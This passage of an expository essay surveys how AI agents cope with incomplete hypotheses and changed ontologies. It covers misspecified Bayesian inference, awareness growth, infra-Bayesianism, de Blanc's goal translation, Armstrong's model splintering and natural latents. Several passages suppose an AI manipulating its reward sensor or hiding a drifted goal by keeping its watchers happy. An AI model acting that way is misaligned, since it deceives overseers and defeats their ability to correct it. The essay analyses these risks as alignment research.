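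These odds only compare the listed hypotheses with each other, so they cannot show that the whole list is bad. An engineer could detect the problem by testing the hypothesis the agent considers most likely, that the coin is fair, against the data. A fair coin has less than one chance in a billion of producing 400 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses, so the engineer would know that something was wrong. After 100 tosses this test is much weaker, because a fair coin gives 40 or fewer heads about 3% of the time, but the agent is already nearly certain. People overseeing an AI with a fixed list of hypotheses therefore cannot treat its confidence as evidence that its designers listed the right ones.

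### When more data does not repair prediction

The coin-tossing agent settles on the better of its two options, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that a Bayesian can fail for a very long time to settle on the best option on its list. Their computer experiments used linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs. The models on the list used from 0 to 50 inputs, but only the first four inputs mattered. Every model assumed that the random noise in the data was equally large everywhere.

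In the misspecified version of the experiment, the noise assumption was false. Half the data points had no noise, with every input and the outcome exactly zero, and the others had more noise than usual. The list still contained a four-input model that gave the correct average outcome for any inputs, but standard Bayesian inference favoured models with many useless inputs, predicted badly, and overestimated its accuracy. It recovered only with far more data than it needed when the noise assumption was true.

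Recovery took longer when the list included models with up to 100 inputs instead of 50, and the trend suggested that with infinitely many inputs it would never happen. The extra models did no harm when the noise assumption was true. Designers therefore can't assume that adding more hypotheses of the same kind will make up for a false assumption they all share.

The failure resembles rebuilding forbidden concepts from permitted ones. A Bayesian predicts with a weighted blend of models. When all the inputs are zero, the models' coefficients have no effect and the models nearly agree, but elsewhere complex models with different coefficients disagree. The blend is therefore confident at the zero points and uncertain elsewhere, which imitates varying noise that no model on the list can express. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that such a blend can assign higher probability to the data than any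 single listed model does, while making worse predictions of the average outcome.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, makes the agent learn more cautiously. It takes the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the data and raises it to a power η between 0 and 1, which it chooses by checking how well past predictions turned out. An agent with η = 1 is an ordinary Bayesian, whereas one with η = 0 ignores the data. An η of 0.4 would reduce the coin-tossing agent's odds from 4,700 to 1 to about 29 to 1. SafeBayes performed far better than standard inference in the misspecified experiments, and nearly as well, sometimes better, when the model was correct. But it adds no hypotheses to the list, so the coin-tossing agent would still drift towards 50%. Grünwald and van Ommen also admit that they chose an "evil" test case and that further study is needed to find out how often real data cause the same trouble.

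### Decisions in a small world

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In this theory, a person considers a list of possible states of the world and works out what each available act would lead to in each state. The person then picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of its consequences weighted by the probabilities of the states.

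Savage knew that nobody could list everything that might happen in a lifetime. People instead use "small worlds", simplified sets of states suited to the decision. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three acts, the decision fits in a table with six entries.

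A small world is adequate if the details it leaves out would not change the choice. Suppose the sixth egg smells fine but carries salmonella. The table classes this egg as good, so the outcome listed for using it is "six-egg omelette", and no listed outcome includes everyone falling ill. The cook can calculate expected utilities correctly from this table and still serve the omelette half raw.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that Savage's theory assumes complete knowledge of the possible acts and consequences. The theory covers a person who doesn't know which state is true, but not one who has never thought of one of the states. Economists and philosophers call the second condition "unawareness" and the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth".

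Unawareness is especially dangerous when an agent binds itself to a plan. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post about AI systems with very general abilities, warns that such a system might make a catastrophic strategic commitment because its prior lacks an important hypothesis. For example, the other side in a negotiation might hold an attitude towards fairness that the system has never conceived of. Committing earlier leaves less time to discover such possibilities.

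### How beliefs should change when the list grows

If people can extend the list between runs, or an open system can extend its own list, the agent needs a rule for fitting the new possibility into its old beliefs. Bayes' rule does not provide one, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed one in *Reverse Bayesianism* (working paper 2010, final version 2013).

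One way to list the possible states is to build them from acts and consequences. A state specifies what every act would lead to, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

An agent may also know of an act and a consequence without believing that the act could cause the consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but had given the link between them zero probability, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

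Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between old probabilities. If P is the agent's belief before the discovery and P⁺ its belief afterwards, then for old states *A* and *B*,

P⁺(*A*) ÷ P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*).

When a new act splits each old state into a group of new states, the rule applies to the groups. The rule gets its name because an ordinary Bayesian who later ruled out the new states would return to the original beliefs.

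Suppose the coin-tossing agent realises after its 100 tosses that the heads rate could also be 40%. The rule keeps the odds of the 50% hypothesis against the 20% hypothesis at 4,700 to 1. If the agent gives the new hypothesis a probability of 10%, its confidence in the 50% hypothesis falls from 99.98% to 89.98%. But the rule does not determine what probability the new hypothesis should get. If all three hypotheses had been on the list from the start with equal priors, the same tosses would have given the 40% hypothesis, which is the true one, a probability of 88%. To use that figure, the agent would have to pretend it had held a prior for a hypothesis it had never considered.

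Suppose the agent discovers that a known act can have a consequence it had thought impossible, and learns that the probability of this is δ. Chakravarty and colleagues show that δ, which still has to be supplied from outside, fixes all the new probabilities if the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent. Each old state keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its probability, and the new states share the rest in proportion to the probabilities of the old states they resemble. Independence is plausible for groundwater pollution from fracking and fires from imported liquefied gas, but it fails for HIV infection through shared needles and through unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is.

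### When the old ratios should change

Philosophers have found cases in which a sensible person would break the ratio rule. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a guest staying in a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 50%. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If the ratios among all the old statements stay fixed, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 40% each, and give the other tenant 20%. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 60%.

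Mahtani's second case has the same logical form. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Treating this like the singing case would keep heads and lion equal at 40% each and give Stonehenge 20%. Tails would then be more likely than heads, which is absurd. Heads and tails should stay at 50% each, and Stonehenge's share should come only from the lion's.

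The two cases have the same form but need opposite answers, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the ratio rule will handle both. She explains the difference by arguing that people have attitudes towards possibilities they are not consciously considering. A guest who knows the flat well would be astonished to find another tenant, while a first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised. An AI whose beliefs consist only of probabilities over listed statements has nothing that represents this difference.

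Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives cases in which a new idea is itself evidence about old ones. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend suggests that the two of them may be planning a surprise party for you. Once you think of this, an affair becomes less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you have observed nothing new.

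The same thing can happen when a discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, you wonder whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio rule holds when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between the old possibilities, but is not a general requirement of rationality.

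Defenders of the rule can split such cases into two steps, in which the agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learns from it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formalizes this idea, with the ratio rule as the special case where the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step account artificial because no separate evidence arrives to justify the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead argues that the agent must first work out how its set of possibilities has changed, and only then extend its probabilities to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that a theory of the first step is missing.

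Arguments from general principles have not settled the matter either. According to Pettigrew, different arguments support the same rule for learning from evidence but different rules for awareness growth. An engineer who adds a concept to a system's vocabulary may therefore need to revise the system's existing beliefs, and no accepted formula determines how.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

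An agent could prepare for omissions by including a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with a prior above zero. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" does not by itself give a probability for, say, 40 heads in 100 tosses.

The question has an answer if the designers know what kind of thing is missing. Suppose the catch-all means "some other fixed heads rate, with all rates equally likely", and it starts with a probability of 1%, while the two original hypotheses share the rest. After 40 heads in 100 tosses, its probability is only about 2%. After 400 heads in 1,000, it exceeds 99.99%, so the agent discovers that its original list was incomplete. But this catch-all only adds more heads rates to the list. It doesn't include a coin that someone switches halfway through, or a machine that chooses each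 result according to the agent's last bet.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that an unrestricted catch-all may not make sense to the agent. To understand "everything else", the agent would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities, and by assumption it can't describe some of them. They accept that an agent may entertain vague hypotheses of this kind, but deny that rationality requires it. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the case against catch-alls fails. On this view, awareness growth means learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities the agent already covered, so orthodox Bayesianism needs no new rule.

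An agent may be able to estimate how often something unknown will turn up without being able to describe it. If a naturalist has caught 100 beetles and ten of them belong to species caught only once, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species at about 10%. The naturalist can't use this estimate to predict the new species' traits, such as whether its bite is dangerous. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) examines such sampling and when the discovery of a new kind of object should leave the relative likelihoods of the familiar kinds unchanged.

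To make decisions, the agent also has to judge how good or bad the unknown would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet describe. The extended theory represents such people as assigning a utility to these consequences as well as a probability of finding them. A low utility would make an AI cautious in unfamiliar situations, and a high one would make it explore them. In a closed system, the designers would have to choose this utility in advance, without knowing what it will apply to.

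### Universal priors

A universal prior avoids having to choose a list of hypotheses by including every one that a computer program can express. It underlies Solomonoff induction, the idealised prediction method from which the search for diamonds began. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs get more weight but none starts at zero. A 100-bit program, for example, starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

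If some program describes the true process, the agent will eventually predict almost as well as that program. How long this takes depends on how complex the true process is and how much evidence each observation provides. In the coin example, each toss provides on average about 0.029 bits of evidence for the true rate of 40% over the false rate of 50%. If the program for the true rate were 100 bits longer than the program for the false rate, it would take about 3,400 tosses to make up the difference.

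Solomonoff induction removes the closed list only in theory. The method is uncomputable, so any real machine can consider only some programs, and the true one may again be missing. The guarantee also assumes that the environment is computable. A world containing a perfect Solomonoff reasoner would not be computable, so the reasoner could not have an exact hypothesis about any world that included it. No prior can recover information that the inputs leave out, as with the four-box triage screen.

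### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary hypothesis is a single distribution that gives an exact probability for every observation. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. The agent chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

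For the coin, one such hypothesis might be that the heads rate can change in any way from toss to toss but always stays between 30% and 50%. A ticket that pays £1 on heads is then worth at least 30p on average. The agent would buy it for 25p but refuse it at 45p. The misspecified Bayesian, convinced that the rate is 50%, would buy at 45p and lose 5p per ticket on average.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a family of models that leave even more unsaid. In each situation, a model recommends one action and gives a minimum for a combined score, based on the immediate reward and the situation that follows. It makes no prediction about any other action. An agent could use such a model to act well without an accurate description of everything around it. The research has also moved beyond pure theory, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical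 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard methods in the worst case. (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains agents through rewards.)

The approach assumes only that at least one of the sets contains the truth, which is weaker than assuming that one exact hypothesis is true. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, the example hypothesis is false and its guarantees no longer hold. Designers can widen the set, but an agent that allows every rate from 0% to 100% will never pay anything for a ticket on heads. Designers also have to define the sets and the utilities in some vocabulary, and the worst case covers only harms that can be described in that vocabulary.

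## What happens to an agent's goals when its ontology is replaced

An agent that adopts new concepts has to work out what its goals mean in the new terms, as well as what it now believes. Suppose programmers build an AI to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the AI later replaces its physics with quantum theory, its world model may contain fields but no atoms, so its goal would no longer refer to anything in the model. This problem is called an ontological crisis, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to solve it for some very simple agents.

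Designers could avoid the crisis by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, because its sensors stay the same when its theory of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this option because people want an AI to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate directly. For example, an AI rewarded for a high thermometer reading could hold a match to the thermometer. He also rejects keeping the ontology fixed, since he thinks such an agent would not be very powerful, which leaves the option of translating the goal into the new ontology.

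### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent's sensors register a reading. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of each possible next state given the current one. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and sensor readings are the same in every model because they belong to its body.

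The programmers have written a utility function *U*, which gives a value to every state of the old model. To apply *U* to the new model, the agent needs a map φ that matches each new state with old states. The map can be uncertain, for example matching a new state with each of two old states at 50% probability. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by these probabilities.

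De Blanc wants the map to depend only on how the two models work, not on the labels given to their states. If the models are the same apart from their labels, the map should pair each state with its exact counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

He looks for such a map together with a second one, φ⁻¹, which runs from the old model to the new and need not be an exact inverse of φ. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. The agent can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model, 1 the new one, and the steps run from right to left. The same should hold in the other direction. The models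 should also agree about the sensors, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that also determines which wrong hypothesis a misspecified Bayesian settles on. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

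Here *D* adds up the divergences for every starting state, and Σₓ adds up the results for every action.

### A corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so place 4 has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

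De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Hill climbing can get stuck on a mediocre answer that no small change improves, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows how the best result matches each new place with the old ones.

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Utility |
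|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The map matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and divides the new middle place almost evenly between two old places. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. He allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer that it stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

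No map between these models can be perfect. In the new corridor, a step right from place 2 leads to place 3. If the agent makes the same prediction through the old model, it gives place 3 a probability of only 28% and place 4 about 72%. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. The ends always come back as themselves, and the old middle places do so about 85% of the time. But the new middle place does so only 28% of the time, because the old model has nothing that corresponds to it.

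The goal in this example is also easy to carry over, since both corridors have a right end. Suppose the programmers had instead told the agent to stand in the third of the four places, because a heater is there. With the same map, new place 4 gets a utility of 1 and new place 3 gets about 0.5, so the agent goes to place 4. That is correct if the heater is one step from the right end and wrong if it is two steps from the left end. These are the same position in the four-place model, and neither model contains the programmers' reason for choosing it.

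De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped it would lead to further work. It covers only one class of models, and the search takes too much computation for large models. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if quantities vary continuously. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since an AI that serves human values might need to reinterpret them the same way.

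### An agent that cannot leave its ontology

De Blanc's agent switches from one model to another, but Paul Christiano pointed out that many imagined AIs could never do this. If the designers write an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent can only consider hypotheses in that ontology. Surprising evidence will leave it increasingly confused or, if the ontology is expressive enough, lead it to model its observations with the old concepts. The utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

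AIXI-atomic can conceive only of universes made of classical atoms. The encyclopedia article that describes it, *Ontology identification problem*, supposes that its designers want it to make diamonds, which they define in terms of those atoms. When quantum experiments convince the agent that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating its surroundings, it starts trying to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. The article does not predict how the agent would act on this goal, but the agent would have no reason to make the diamonds its designers wanted, because it regards everything around it as a simulation.

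The article also explains why this agent behaves exactly like one that understands modern physics but does not care about it. An agent ignores the diamonds in universes made of quarks if it gives those universes zero probability, or if it believes in them but assigns them all the same value. So restricting what an AI can believe can have the same effect as restricting what it values.

A fixed ontology therefore prevents an ontological crisis without protecting the goal, and it may make the failure harder to notice. When an agent replaces its model, its designers have a definite moment to check how the goal was translated, but an agent confined to one ontology only shifts probability between hypotheses, as it does after any observation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about ordinary AIXI, which can represent both classical and quantum physics. AIXI would move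 smoothly from one to the other, and nothing in its algorithm would mark the change as unusual.

### What a failed translation could do

Armstrong also considered what might happen if an agent changes its ontology and a method like de Blanc's fails. His example is an AI that seeks to maximise pleasure over time and then learns the theory of relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. For a traveller at 99% of the speed of light, one year passes while clocks on Earth record about seven. If the AI counts time by Earth's clocks, each year of a traveller's happiness counts as about seven, so it may send happy people off at enormous speed. If it counts how much happiness people experience before some date on Earth, travellers experience less, so it may forbid anyone to move. Both ways of counting match the original goal at everyday speeds.

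He sorted the possible outcomes by how much of the old goal remains.

| Outcome | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its goal becomes meaningless and it cannot affect how well it scores | Likelihood unclear | Low |
| Its goal becomes something alien that it can pursue | People might notice the change | Very high |
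| Its goal resembles the old one with many errors | The change is hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a few errors | Some safety precautions may still work, with a small chance of a tolerable result | High |

Armstrong thought the first outcome was unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would have caused the crisis, so it would probably understand the new theory. The second could occur if the new goal gave very different values to situations that differ only in the exact positions of molecules. The AI could not control such details, so he expected it to do nothing. He thought a goal that resembled the old one but had many errors would be more dangerous than an alien one, because people would be less likely to notice the change.

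Christiano disagreed with several of these ratings. He argued that an AI about as intelligent as a person would realise that it should keep the people watching it happy, so an alien goal might be no easier to detect than one that resembles the original. He also doubted that an AI would do nothing just because its goal was hard to affect. It might gather resources to find out whether it could affect the goal, or act to benefit the unlikely worlds in which it could. Armstrong replied that he meant a goal the AI could not affect at all, and that an action that helps in some unlikely worlds would do harm in others. Another reader answered that an AI could never be certain that it could not affect its goal, since its own hardware might be faulty.

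Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI with an incoherent goal would not necessarily stop, because some of its parts may continue to work. He thought that people who expect it to stop are imagining a confused person. In his example, one subsystem manages the AI's memory and does some planning of its own, normally in service of the main goal, and another rewrites the AI's code to improve it. If the main goal no longer favours any action over any other, the code-writing subsystem may take its direction from the memory manager, and the whole AI could end up pursuing better memory management.

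Yudkowsky concluded that designers who want an AI to shut down safely in a crisis must build in that response beforehand. Even then, the instruction is difficult to word, because an AI told to become quiet and harmless could try to make the rest of the universe as quiet and harmless as possible.

All of this concerns hypothetical agents with explicit utility functions, and Christiano considered it quite unlikely that designers would build a powerful AI this way. He thought the more important problem was how an AI extends its values to new situations, whether or not its ontology changes. He expected an AI that does this well before a crisis to keep doing so during one.

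### Finding the diamonds again

Training an AI on examples does not remove the need for translation. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes programmers who want a system to produce diamond and think of matter as made of indivisible atoms. They label possible outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the system learns to rate outcomes from these labels. To connect the labels to the system's world model, they write a tool that finds atoms in the model.

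The system then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon in it. The system becomes indifferent between all the outcomes its best theory predicts, and the small probabilities it still gives to other theories determine what it does. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a world in which indivisible carbon atoms are hidden somewhere. One plan would produce a tonne of real diamond if nuclear physics is correct and nothing in the hidden-atom world. Another would produce nothing if nuclear physics is correct and one gram in the hidden-atom world. The system values the first plan at zero and the second at a millionth of a gram, so it chooses the second.

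A chemist who learned that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, would go on counting diamonds. The ontology identification problem is how to make an AI do the same, by finding what its goal refers to in whatever model it currently uses. Soares suggests that the system might keep its labelled examples and reinterpret them each time it finds a better model, but thinks this idea needs new insights to state precisely.

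*Ontology identification problem* considers a program that finds diamond by searching the AI's model for a structure instead of a name. It could look for things made of six units of each of three kinds, with each thing joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. If the programmers understood the AI's modelling language well enough, they could repeat the search whenever the AI's theory changed. The AI could also ask its programmers when it was unsure, but it would first have to identify them. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, a discovery that leaves it unable to identify diamonds may also leave it unable to identify programmers.

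Even a successful search leaves some decisions to make. Carbon-14 has the same chemistry as ordinary carbon but two more neutrons, and someone who knew nothing about neutrons could not have said whether it should count as carbon. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people describe a person as a combination of abilities, they have to decide how to treat an animal that has only some of them, and the old concept of a person may not tell them how. Translating a goal can therefore settle a moral question without anyone noticing.

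An AI could run into this problem without overturning physics. It might find a faster way to do calculations about diamonds and change how it represents them. According to the article, such changes will probably come much earlier than discoveries about matter. A realistic AI would also describe the world at several levels, using wings to design an aircraft and atoms to study its fuel. Soares thinks research on multi-level models would help, because people usually have goals about things much larger than atoms. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a master's-level work from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have grouped together many problems of different difficulty, including changes in how finely a model divides the world, and that each needs its own method.

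A more recent proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, starts with a large network that has already formed its own concept of diamonds from text, images and other data. Further training is supposed to make the AI value whatever that concept refers to, so programmers would not have to write a definition that describes carbon correctly. The AI must then keep valuing diamonds until it is intelligent enough to manage changes in its own values, but its goal could drift before then.

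### Model splintering

Armstrong later treated ontological crises as an extreme case of a more common problem he named model splintering. A concept splinters when a more detailed model divides it into parts that no longer go together. People once used "honour" to mean integrity, reputation, noble rank and chastity all at once. Someone who now wants to promote honour has to decide which of these to promote.

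In his formal version, a model has a set of features, a set of environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A refinement covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. Suppose the function *q* takes a detailed description of an environment and drops the new details. If *R* is a reward defined on the old model, then a reward *R*\* on the refined model is a valid extension if

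*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

for every environment *e* that the old model could describe. Many different rewards can satisfy this condition.

Armstrong's main example comes from Yudkowsky. A factory handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that don't glow, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow. An AI gets 1 point for each red object. It then starts to record texture, shape and glow as well as colour. The new rule could give 1 point for each cube, or half a point each for being a cube and being smooth. It could also give 1 point for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth, 0.5 for not glowing and −1 for being red. All these rules give the same scores for everything the factory has handled. But a smooth blue cube that doesn't glow would score 0 under the original rule and 2 under the last one.

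One can always contrive an extension of the old reward that gives a different answer, such as "count red objects except this one", so Armstrong considers only simple extensions. Splintering occurs when two of these give clearly different answers in the new model. He acknowledges that the definition depends on vague terms such as "simply" and "approximately equal".

The definition is still useful because it suggests that an AI whose reward splinters can ask a person which extension they meant, or act more cautiously until it knows. Suppose the AI learns to detect metals and finds that every rube in its training examples contained palladium, while many in the wider world contain vanadium. It can then tell that its training did not settle whether the metal matters. Armstrong adds that the AI should compare its new model directly with the training examples rather than with the model it used last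 week, because it may already have adopted an interpretation that the examples did not support.

Readers of the proposal found cases that it does not cover. An AI can encounter unfamiliar situations without refining its model. For example, an image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat, even though the features it uses have not changed. The simplest extension of a goal can also be the wrong one. A factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, and a robot that sorts every rube it recognises would take the exhibit apart. One reader warned that measures of uncertainty will not detect every dangerous situation, and Armstrong agreed that detection is a matter of degree.

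In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described extending concepts correctly as, in a sense, the very centre of AI alignment. Some cases are easy, such as a car painted an unusual colour, which is obviously still a car. He put extreme changes of ontology at the hard end, where it may be really unclear what to do.

### Concepts that survive translation

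A goal might be safer if it is built on concepts that any good model of the world will contain. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that such concepts exist, and Ruthenis's plan for a readable world model relies on this hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a given concept.

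They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers instead of observing. The latent variables may be completely different, since two models can predict the same things by different means. A latent variable Λ (lambda) is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

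- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives it no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy.** An agent can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

For example, two newspapers print last night's lottery number, and each also prints its own crossword. A reader can learn the number from either paper, so it meets the redundancy condition. If the number is the only thing that connects the papers, it also meets the mediation condition. The first paper's crossword fails the redundancy condition because a reader can't work it out from the second paper.

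By the central theorem, any variable that meets the mediation condition determines any variable that meets the redundancy condition. This is because anything both papers reveal is information they share, and a variable that explains everything they share must include it. So if Alice's concept is natural and Bob has any complete explanation of how *X*₁ and *X*₂ are connected, her concept can be calculated from his explanation.

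Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other concept comes with this guarantee, provided that Alice's own latent variable explains the connection. Bob's latent variable could be the full text of the first newspaper, which counts as an explanation because someone who knows that text learns nothing more about the second newspaper by rereading the first. So if Alice's concept can be calculated from any latent variable Bob might use, it can be calculated from the first newspaper alone. By the same argument, it can also be calculated from the second newspaper alone. Together, these two facts are the redundancy condition.

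The theorem allows for small errors in both conditions. In the worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always match. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, compared with one bit for a single fair toss. The mediation condition holds exactly, so by the theorem the coin's bias determines the majority side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

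Temperature, a more useful example, is approximately natural. Any sizeable portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, measuring the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about those in another. This helps the AI that has to heat a room. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two portions of air and explains what connects them, then the model contains temperature in some form, even if it does not contain atoms. Wentworth and Lorell propose that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to outlast their current theory.

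The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it. An agent usually adopts a new theory because it predicts something better than the old one, so the guarantee covers only the observations on which the two theories agree.

### Objections to natural latents

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent variable. An exact natural latent must be a fact that each observation always reveals, and it must account for everything that connects the two. A parent's height and a child's height are related, but neither fixes any interesting fact about the other, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. Approximate natural latents are more common, but they don't always exist either.

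The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is hard to relax, because even a small difference can give them completely different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which one agent is almost certain that a cable carries a million random bits perfectly, while the other is almost certain that the cable is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second's contains no information.

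Some readers did not consider this a flaw, since a little evidence should sometimes change concepts a lot. A short scientific paper, for example, can reasonably change how a researcher divides up a subject. One reader argued that a realistic agent would keep two ontologies, one for each theory of the cable, and assign probabilities to them. The post also describes a way of constructing the latent variables that limits the disagreement, but the limit gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows. An AI that knows much more than its designers will not predict exactly what they predict, so this weakness affects the case that matters most for alignment.

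Researchers have made more progress on another gap, between deterministic and "stochastic" natural latents. The redundancy condition requires a concept that each observation determines, but stochastic natural latents, which contain some randomness of their own, are easier to find in practice. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one, with errors at most nine times as large. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step.

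In *Redux* (August 2026), Lorell announced a new proof. He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Contributors to the project soon reduced this factor to 96, and tests suggest that the true value is about 2. If the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic one an error of 1.8 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no concept can contain, while a factor of 96 allows about 0.1 bits.

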